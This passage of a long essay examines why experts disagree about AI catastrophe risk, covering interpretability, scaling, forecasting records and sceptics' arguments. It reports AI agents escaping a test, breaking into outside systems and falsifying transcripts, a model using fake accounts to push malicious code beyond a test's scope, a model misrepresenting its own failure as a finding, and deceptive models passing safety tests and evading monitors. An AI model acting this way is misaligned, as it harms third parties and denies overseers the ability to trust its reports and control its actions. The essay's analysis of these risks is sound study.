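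The figures on switching AIs off have the same weakness. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 15 per cent of them, or four people, thought AIs could always be turned off. None of the four can have been safety researchers, whose average answer was too low for even one of them to have agreed. If all eight safety researchers were among the 26, then four of the other 18 people, or 22 per cent, thought AIs could always be turned off. That is still well below 41 per cent, but in a group of 18 the difference could easily be due to chance.

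Even a solid correlation wouldn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first, since worried people have more reason to read about alignment. Ballantyne's astrology example applies here too. A survey would surely find that people who know more astrological terms believe in astrology more, but that wouldn't mean the doubters need to read more about it.

The most concerned participants in Field's study were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning, so a sceptic could make the opposite argument, that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work. Field instead suggests that these participants are more interested in future systems than in existing ones. That is reasonable, but a difference in interests could equally explain what sceptics haven't read. Field tried to test cause and effect by giving participants a short reading, but it had little measurable effect.

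### Does knowledge reduce disagreement about other risks?

Research on climate change gives another reason to doubt that knowledge alone settles arguments about risk. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, surveyed 1,540 American adults. Overall, concern fell slightly as scientific knowledge and skill with numbers increased, although it should have risen if people were unconcerned because they didn't understand the science. Concern rose a little among people with egalitarian and communitarian values and fell among those with hierarchical and individualist values, so the gap between the two groups was widest among their most knowledgeable members. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people use their reasoning skills to defend their group's position.

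This doesn't happen with every subject. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, found the pattern for climate change, evolution and stem-cell research, among other subjects, but little sign of political or religious polarisation over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Knowledge seems to divide people mainly when a subject is already tied to their identity. AI risk may be becoming such a subject, since Field reports that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with people using "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults.

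These studies measured the public's general scientific knowledge, but the specialisation claim is about experts who haven't learned one particular argument. The closest comparison I know of in climate research is more favourable to the deficit explanation.

In *Knowledge as a driver of public perceptions about climate change reassessed*, Shi, Visschers and colleagues (2016) surveyed people in six countries and measured different kinds of climate knowledge separately. People who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, while those who knew more about its physical characteristics were equally or less concerned. By analogy, a researcher might learn a great deal about neural networks without becoming more worried about AI, yet become more worried after hearing an explanation of how misalignment arises.

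We can't tell from Field's results which of these patterns holds for AI experts. If knowledge polarised them, opinions would be more spread out among people who knew the alignment literature well, but Field reports only averages, percentages and correlations. Even if the spread were reported, it would be weak evidence, because only about two dozen people knew the literature well and a third of them were safety researchers.

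### When should an outsider defer to specialists?

Ballantyne suspects that most important questions can't be answered without some trespassing, and recommends doing it with colleagues from the other field who can supply evidence and criticism. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. To defer, in their sense, is to take other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously, so a trespasser can defer and still end up disagreeing.

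Deciding whom to defer to is harder. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects to Ballantyne's argument by questioning who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is awkward for alignment because the field grew out of concern about AI risk. If only alignment researchers count as experts, the definition excludes most of the people who looked into that concern, found it unconvincing and went to work on something else.

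Deference also works best when the specialists agree. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the split among eminent AI scientists as a sign that the field is technically immature. It contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where it supposes that practically every scientist would have seen global thermonuclear war as a serious danger. Unlike specialisation, immaturity can explain why people with the same training disagree. That fits the LEAP panel, where views varied far more between individuals than between professions. But immaturity doesn't favour either camp, because the theory behind the warnings is as new as the technology.

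An outsider can still defer to experts on parts of the question. Alignment researchers, and the machine-learning researchers who study the same training methods, are best placed to judge whether a given method reliably produces the goals its designers wanted. Security researchers and biologists know more about the damage a hostile system could do, and economists and political scientists know more about how companies and governments might respond. Ballantyne suggests that experts can stay within their competence by making conditional claims. For example, an alignment researcher could say that systems far more capable than people will probably be misaligned if companies build them with today's methods, and leave others to judge whether companies will do so.

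Nobody specialises in the overall probability of catastrophe, which combines all of these judgements. A vision researcher who has never read the alignment literature has good reason to be less sure that the risk is negligible. One who has read it and can say which step of the argument for risk fails need not defer to alignment researchers on the overall probability. Alignment researchers would do better to answer the objection than to point out that the objector works in another field.

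## How well does anyone understand current AI systems, and does it matter to the dispute?

Engineers can see every number inside an AI system and describe exactly how they trained it, but they can explain only parts of how it turns a question into an answer. On the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers write of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". This ignorance makes it hard to rule out that a system has dangerous goals. Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk disagree partly over whether it is also a reason to expect such goals.

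### How training makes a system opaque

What a language model does depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that nobody chose one by one. Programmers also write code for the model, but most of it describes how to multiply and add those numbers. In a payroll program, by contrast, a programmer wrote a line that starts overtime after 40 hours, so if the program underpays people, another programmer can find the line and correct it. People who know ordinary software often assume that someone wrote each rule in an AI system too.

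The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are nonsense. The training program shows the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word, and measures how wrong the prediction was. For each weight, it works out whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages of training reward answers that people like or solutions that pass a check, but they too adjust the weights, which number in the trillions in the largest models. The developers choose the text, the rewards and the layout of the network, and the rest is a by-product of reducing error. Henry (2026) reports in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that the physicist Barak Shoshany told a university audience that developers "grow" modern AIs instead of programming them.

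Even a network small enough to write out in full can be hard to read. Take one with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- unit 1 = *a* + *b*
- unit 2 = *a* + *b* − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- output = unit 1 − 2 × unit 2

Nothing about this network is hidden, but few people could tell at a glance what it does. They could find out by trying all four possible inputs.

| *a* | *b* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
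|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. No single number in the network stands for "one but not both". Changing the 2 in the last line to a 1 makes the network detect whether at least one input is 1, and changing the 2 to a 0 makes the network count the inputs that are 1. Unit 1 stays the same in all three cases, so the same number can serve quite different functions depending on the numbers around it.

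A second network gives the same four answers as the first but computes them differently. Its first unit is *a* − *b* and its second is *b* − *a*, each replaced by 0 if negative, and its output is their sum. Training could have produced either network. But if *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. Testing both networks on every input in the table would not have revealed this difference. A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to list.

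Henry, who argued in a talk at the same event that AI is not a black box, thinks the phrase mixes up two claims. One is that nobody can look inside, which is false, since anyone who has a model's weights can read its internal state layer by layer. The other is that nobody fully understands what is there, which Henry accepts. Being able to look inside makes progress possible, but it may not bring understanding soon. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

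### Why error is predictable and abilities are less so

Before training a large model, developers can make a fairly accurate forecast of its average error at predicting text. They use scaling laws, formulas that relate this error to the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power. In a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error that training can still remove by about the same fraction.

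The error is so regular partly because it is an average over an enormous number of predictions, which draw on thousands of different skills. If skills appear suddenly but at different model sizes, each jump barely moves the average, so the curve looks smooth. A smooth curve therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular skill will improve smoothly.

An ability can seem to appear suddenly when a task has many steps. If a model must get ten steps right and has a 50 per cent chance on each, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent a step it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent a step it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Someone who scored only the finished task would see almost no success and then a sharp rise, even if the model had improved steadily at the individual steps.

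*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that carefully chosen measures remove some of the irregularity in how performance changes with model size, but it also cites tasks at which larger models do worse, or at which performance falls before it improves as models grow. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on tasks closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

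Other results are more encouraging. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work finding that, under controlled conditions, accuracy often rises with computing power along a simple curve, although later stages of training make models built with similar computing power differ a great deal. *Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a finding that models with the same error on the same data end up with the same abilities. So abilities follow from training in a regular way, but developers often can't predict which ones they will get. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which tries to predict abilities with a neural network instead of a fixed formula, still describes reliable prediction as a challenge.

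This unpredictability could favour either camp. A feared ability might never arrive, or it might arrive before anyone had prepared for it.

### What interpretability researchers can explain

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained AI systems. Researchers hoped to explain networks piece by piece, but many neurons (units like the two in the example above) seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The most famous, in an image model, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, known as superposition, was that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, researchers would have to untangle the concepts before studying them, usually by training a second model that approximates the first but keeps the concepts separate.

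Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and helped to find some of the original examples, so the essay is partly a retraction. It reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights. The audit treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and found that roughly 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, while only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job.

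The essay drew enthusiasm and doubt when it came out in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings.

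Cammarata and Hilton could both be roughly right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to and still be far from knowing how the neurons together produce a decision. In the small network above, anyone can see that unit 1 counts the inputs, but that isn't enough to tell what the network is for.

Researchers can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that several popular interpretability methods similarly give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. An explanation of a trained model is more credible if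 the same method finds nothing in an untrained one.

The interpretability teams at two leading laboratories no longer treat a full explanation of how a model works as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms was hard to produce, and safety staff needed help sooner. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. But newer models depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems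 without it.

Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into words. At any moment, this activity is a long list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe such a list in English and another copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt list is to the original, the more information the description must have carried. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's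 team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Investigators of real incidents may not have even this much. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. It also could not question the main model involved. METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "interpretability". According to the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), many monitoring techniques are new and nobody knows their limits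 well.

### How a company argues that an opaque model is safe

A company that cannot read its models' goals has to use indirect evidence to argue that the models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were probably not concealing any strong abilities, and that the misalignment it already knew about would do little harm. It considered severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, very unlikely given experience with earlier models and the results of tests. If some of this were wrong, safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the damage. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. It listed several limitations of the argument, including that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might detect tests more often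 than it believed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

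The review was "relatively lightweight" because METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though the reviewers state that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed.

Sceptics can fairly quote METR's conclusion, although the reasons behind it also support concern. The main reason is also temporary, because a safety case that rests on a model's limited abilities weakens with each more capable model unless safeguards or understanding improve at the same time. In March, METR (2026) had judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible", and added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is available only after release and covers only misbehaviour that somebody notices.

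### From "nobody understands it" to "it is dangerous"

The argument that opacity makes AI dangerous is mostly about goals. Engineers can't inspect a model's goals directly, so they have to judge them from its behaviour. A deceptive model with enough skill would behave as well in tests as an honest one, because good behaviour gets it released. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist wondered whether a deceptive model would have produced the same safety evidence that Anthropic published with Claude 4 Opus. nostalgebraist is "much less worried" about such things than most people on the forum LessWrong and strongly doubted that this model was dangerous, but very little of that doubt came from Anthropic's evidence.

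Passing a test is evidence that a model is honest only if a deceptive model would be less likely to pass. Suppose someone gives a 5 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and an honest model would certainly pass. If a deceptive model would also certainly pass, the chance stays at 5 per cent after a pass. If a deceptive model would pass only half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 2.6 per cent. The value of the test therefore depends on how often a deceptive model would fail, which is hard to estimate without some way of identifying deceptive models.

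Sceptics can reply that people safely rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete theory of how they work, and everyone relies on other people without fully understanding their brains. So opacity alone doesn't make something dangerous. But clinical trials are informative because an anaesthetic acts the same way outside the trial as in it, whereas a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. People do deceive one another, but others cope because they have long experience of human motives and because one person's power is limited.

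A stronger version of the objection is that testing can replace theory. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* says OpenAI reported in June 2026 that it could forecast a model's behaviour before release by simulating its use, without anyone having to understand the weights. Its median forecast was off by a factor of only 1.5. However, the method could only forecast behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in a million messages is too rare for it, but a service that handled a billion messages a day would produce that fault a thousand times daily. That may be tolerable for ordinary faults, but not for attempts to escape human control, if a single success were enough.

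A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows both the value and the limits of testing. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The test exposed this behaviour without anyone having to understand how the model works internally. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been better trained, or they may have been aware that they were in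 a test. The scores can't establish which explanation is right, even though the two have very different implications for safety.

Another objection is that if nobody knows what goals training produces, those goals could as easily be harmless as harmful. I think it's right that opacity alone doesn't make harm probable. People worried about AI risk need a further premise, usually instrumental convergence, which would make many different goals dangerous. A sceptic can fully understand the opacity and still reject that premise.

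The opacity of current AI systems makes very confident forecasts harder to defend. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but admits a 10 per cent chance of being badly wrong about how these systems work, and would put the risk at 10 per cent if so. Their overall estimate should then be about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the original. Someone who thinks catastrophe nearly certain should lower their estimate for the same reason, though by a smaller factor. How far either should move depends on how likely they think they are to be badly wrong, which can't be worked out from opacity alone.

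### Do sceptics already know this?

The deficit explanation holds only if sceptics overestimate how well engineers understand their systems. Machine-learning researchers probably don't overestimate this by much. They train neural networks and know that nobody wrote the rules those networks follow, and most respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers expected AI systems to remain opaque until at least 2028.

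The explanation is more likely to persuade people who picture AI as ordinary software. Shoshany's talk, a natural place to try it, included a quiz question about which groups fully understand how modern AIs work, and the answer was that nobody does. Henry agreed with that answer, and with Shoshany's point that passing tests proves little if a model can recognise them, but considered the lack of understanding normal for a young science. Informed people can evidently see the same fact as either a warning or a research problem. To find out which reaction is more common, someone would have to ask non-specialists to estimate the risk, explain the lack of understanding to a randomly chosen half of them, and ask everyone again.

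## Do sceptics underestimate what current systems can do?

Experts and superforecasters have both tended to underestimate AI progress, and in 2022 the superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction than the experts, underestimated it more. People concerned about AI risk often say that underestimating AI is the sceptics' main mistake, and that it comes from judging AI by older models, past hype or one failure they happened to see. That probably describes some sceptics, but others have an up-to-date view of what AI can do and still don't expect a catastrophe.

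### Anecdotes about outdated impressions

The direct evidence that sceptics hold outdated impressions is anecdotal. In online discussions, people worried about AI risk describe clever friends who try a model now and then, remember its worst answer and judge AI by it for the next year. They describe other friends who have mostly seen the AI summaries in Google's search results, or who assume that AI is another bubble like cryptocurrency because some of the same investors are promoting it. These stories come from only one side of the dispute. They suggest that the pattern exists but can't show how common it is.

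In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster de Neufville revisits a 2025 judgement that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and might be the wrong tool for the job. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting competition, and de Neufville, who has been working with a company that builds such systems, judged them close to human performance. The models had also learned to count the *r*'s in "strawberry", which earlier ones notoriously failed to do. De Neufville thinks the 2025 judgement was probably true at the time. Someone who formed that view then and stopped checking would have been wrong within a year.

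### What forecasters expected and what happened

Recorded forecasts are better evidence because nobody can revise them afterwards. The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction a median chance of 0.38 per cent also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

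| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives 20 per cent to something that then happens hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because one in five such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error, but they aren't four independent mistakes, since general improvements in language models probably caused all four.

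The domain experts seem better informed than the superforecasters about AI, but they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also expected plants to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the actual 0.01 million tonnes, and the experts were again further off. Perhaps specialists expect more of the technology they work on, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

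Later forecasts by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, also proved too low. One survey, in late 2025, covered the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out beneath the article. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the 2026 forecast amounted to about two.

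The surprise in mathematics was larger. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP asked about them in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent, and a quarter put it below 30 per cent. LEAP's figure for 2030, which Bazir repeats, was 20 per cent.

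In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

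MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In LEAP, a panel of five mathematicians decides what counts as substantial help, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. If the panel accepts either result, the event will have happened about a year after the forecasts. A 20 per cent chance by 2030, spread evenly over the years, is only about 4 per cent a year.

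### How far the forecasters changed their minds

LEAP's members had already begun to expect more from AI before these proofs. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the panel estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

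Most people's expectations changed little over nine months of rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74 per cent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 per cent raised it by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point.

Experts in the same survey forecast time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task AI can manage. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability. The horizon is based on the time people need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos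 model. The rise from 1.5 hours was more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

Superforecasters still expect slower progress than experts on some questions, but no longer on all of them. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. AGI here means AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If superforecasters gave extinction such a small chance in 2022 because they expected little of AI, their estimates of that risk should rise as their expectations do.

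### What AI can and can't do in late 2026

METR usually reports a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

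The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But if those human times were systematically wrong by as much as people ordinarily differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

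Equal proportional increases in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked.

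A more serious limitation is that most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Its November update therefore included tasks that needed judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new tests that AI designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

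AI companies' own data also show a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for research tasks. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticises the extrapolations but still calls the real abilities impressive.

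The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. The best two models met 65 per cent of those standards, but every task would have gone back for revision had a person submitted it. In a pilot experiment, one of those two models, GPT-6 Astra, allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish, so 22 per cent of runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

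Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

Sceptics are fairly accurate, as of late 2026, when they say that AI can't yet take over open-ended research, but the claim that it can't contribute new ideas is out of date. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't contradict Epoch's results, because a computer can check a proof line by line, but no program can tell whether a research plan is worth following. For AI risk, I think the weakness in judgement matters more than the strength in mathematics, since an AI would need good judgement to run a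 long project against human opposition. That weakness may not last, so a sceptic who relies on it has to keep checking whether it's still there.

### Would a more accurate view of AI make sceptics worry?

In the 2022 tournament, the less worried group underestimated AI more, as we would expect if underestimating AI made people calm. But the two groups differed in many other ways, and people on the concerned side underestimate AI too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, albeit on different tasks, so the forecast may turn out to have been about right.

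Comparing individual forecasters gives less support to the idea that sceptics underestimate current systems. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and forecasts of existential risk. This evidence is limited because the accuracy scores also covered questions about energy and weapons, so a person could have scored well overall while being badly wrong about AI. A stricter test would use only the AI questions, but there were so few of them that the scores would be noisy.

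Two survey results more directly separate experts' views of AI's abilities from their views of its danger. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect machines to outperform people much sooner, but their concern did not rise. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe more likely when told to assume rapid progress, but at least half still put the chance at 10 per cent or below.

The same news could alarm one sceptic and barely affect another. Suppose that only very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and two people each give a 20 per cent chance that anyone will build it this century. One thinks that, if built, it would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 1 per cent. Their overall estimates of the risk are therefore 6 per cent and 0.2 per cent. If the evidence of 2026 leads both to raise the chance of very capable AI to 90 per cent, the first person's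 estimate becomes 27 per cent and the second's 0.9 per cent. Both have multiplied their estimates by 4.5, but the second would still count as a sceptic in most surveys.

News of progress should therefore have the most effect on people who find the danger plausible but distant. It is less relevant to someone like LeCun, who already accepts that AI will surpass human intelligence but denies that people would lose control of it. It may even make people enthusiastic about AGI, since some people in the online anecdotes about outdated impressions came to believe that AGI was possible and then wanted to build it.

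Some sceptics also follow the evidence closely. Sayash Kapoor, who suspects that published estimates of extinction risk are too high, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results on them were no surprise.

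## Why do some well-informed experts remain sceptical?

Some sceptics know the systems and the arguments well, but expect AI to develop, or society to respond, in ways that leave people in control. LeCun trusts engineers to make AI safe step by step. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself quickly. Others think extinction is so unlikely that present harms deserve attention instead.

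### LeCun on gradual design

In LeCun and Manyika's interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, because language models understand the physical world poorly and can't plan well. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his hope that human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, probably with a different design. He expects that "we will still be their boss" even when AI systems are better at research than people.

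LeCun's fullest case comes from a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks it down into fifteen premises. He argues that superintelligence won't arrive as a single event, because engineers will first build something about as smart as a cat and will add guardrails at every stage. Social animals evolved a desire to dominate, but he sees little reason for anyone to build that desire into a machine. He expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives and have built-in rules, such as obeying humans. He also expects many developers to have similar technology, so well-behaved AIs can be used against rogue ones. His favourite comparison is the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades, without a general theory of safety.

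The strongest reply is that some failures can't be corrected afterwards. Jet engines became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and fix the next engine. Yampolskiy, who appeared on the same podcast, argued that with existential risks there is no second chance. Gradual progress helps only if engineers learn enough from small failures to prevent the first irreversible one.

LeCun also conceded on the podcast that language models can't have the explicit guardrails he wants. The agents companies released in 2026 run on language models, so his account of safe design describes systems those companies aren't yet selling. He could answer that today's models are too limited to be dangerous. In May he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). That claim became harder to maintain after Claude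 helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

The incidents of 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. He told Forlini that they were "totally preventable", and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, also blames bad engineering. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he says that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. I think this diagnosis is hard to reconcile with LeCun's optimism, because careful engineering can make AI safe only if companies do it, and both men think leading companies don't.

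### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as "normal" technologies in their sense. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. A new capability first has to become a product, then people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits how fast AI can have these effects. For example, AI might find a new drug quickly, but clinical trials would still take years.

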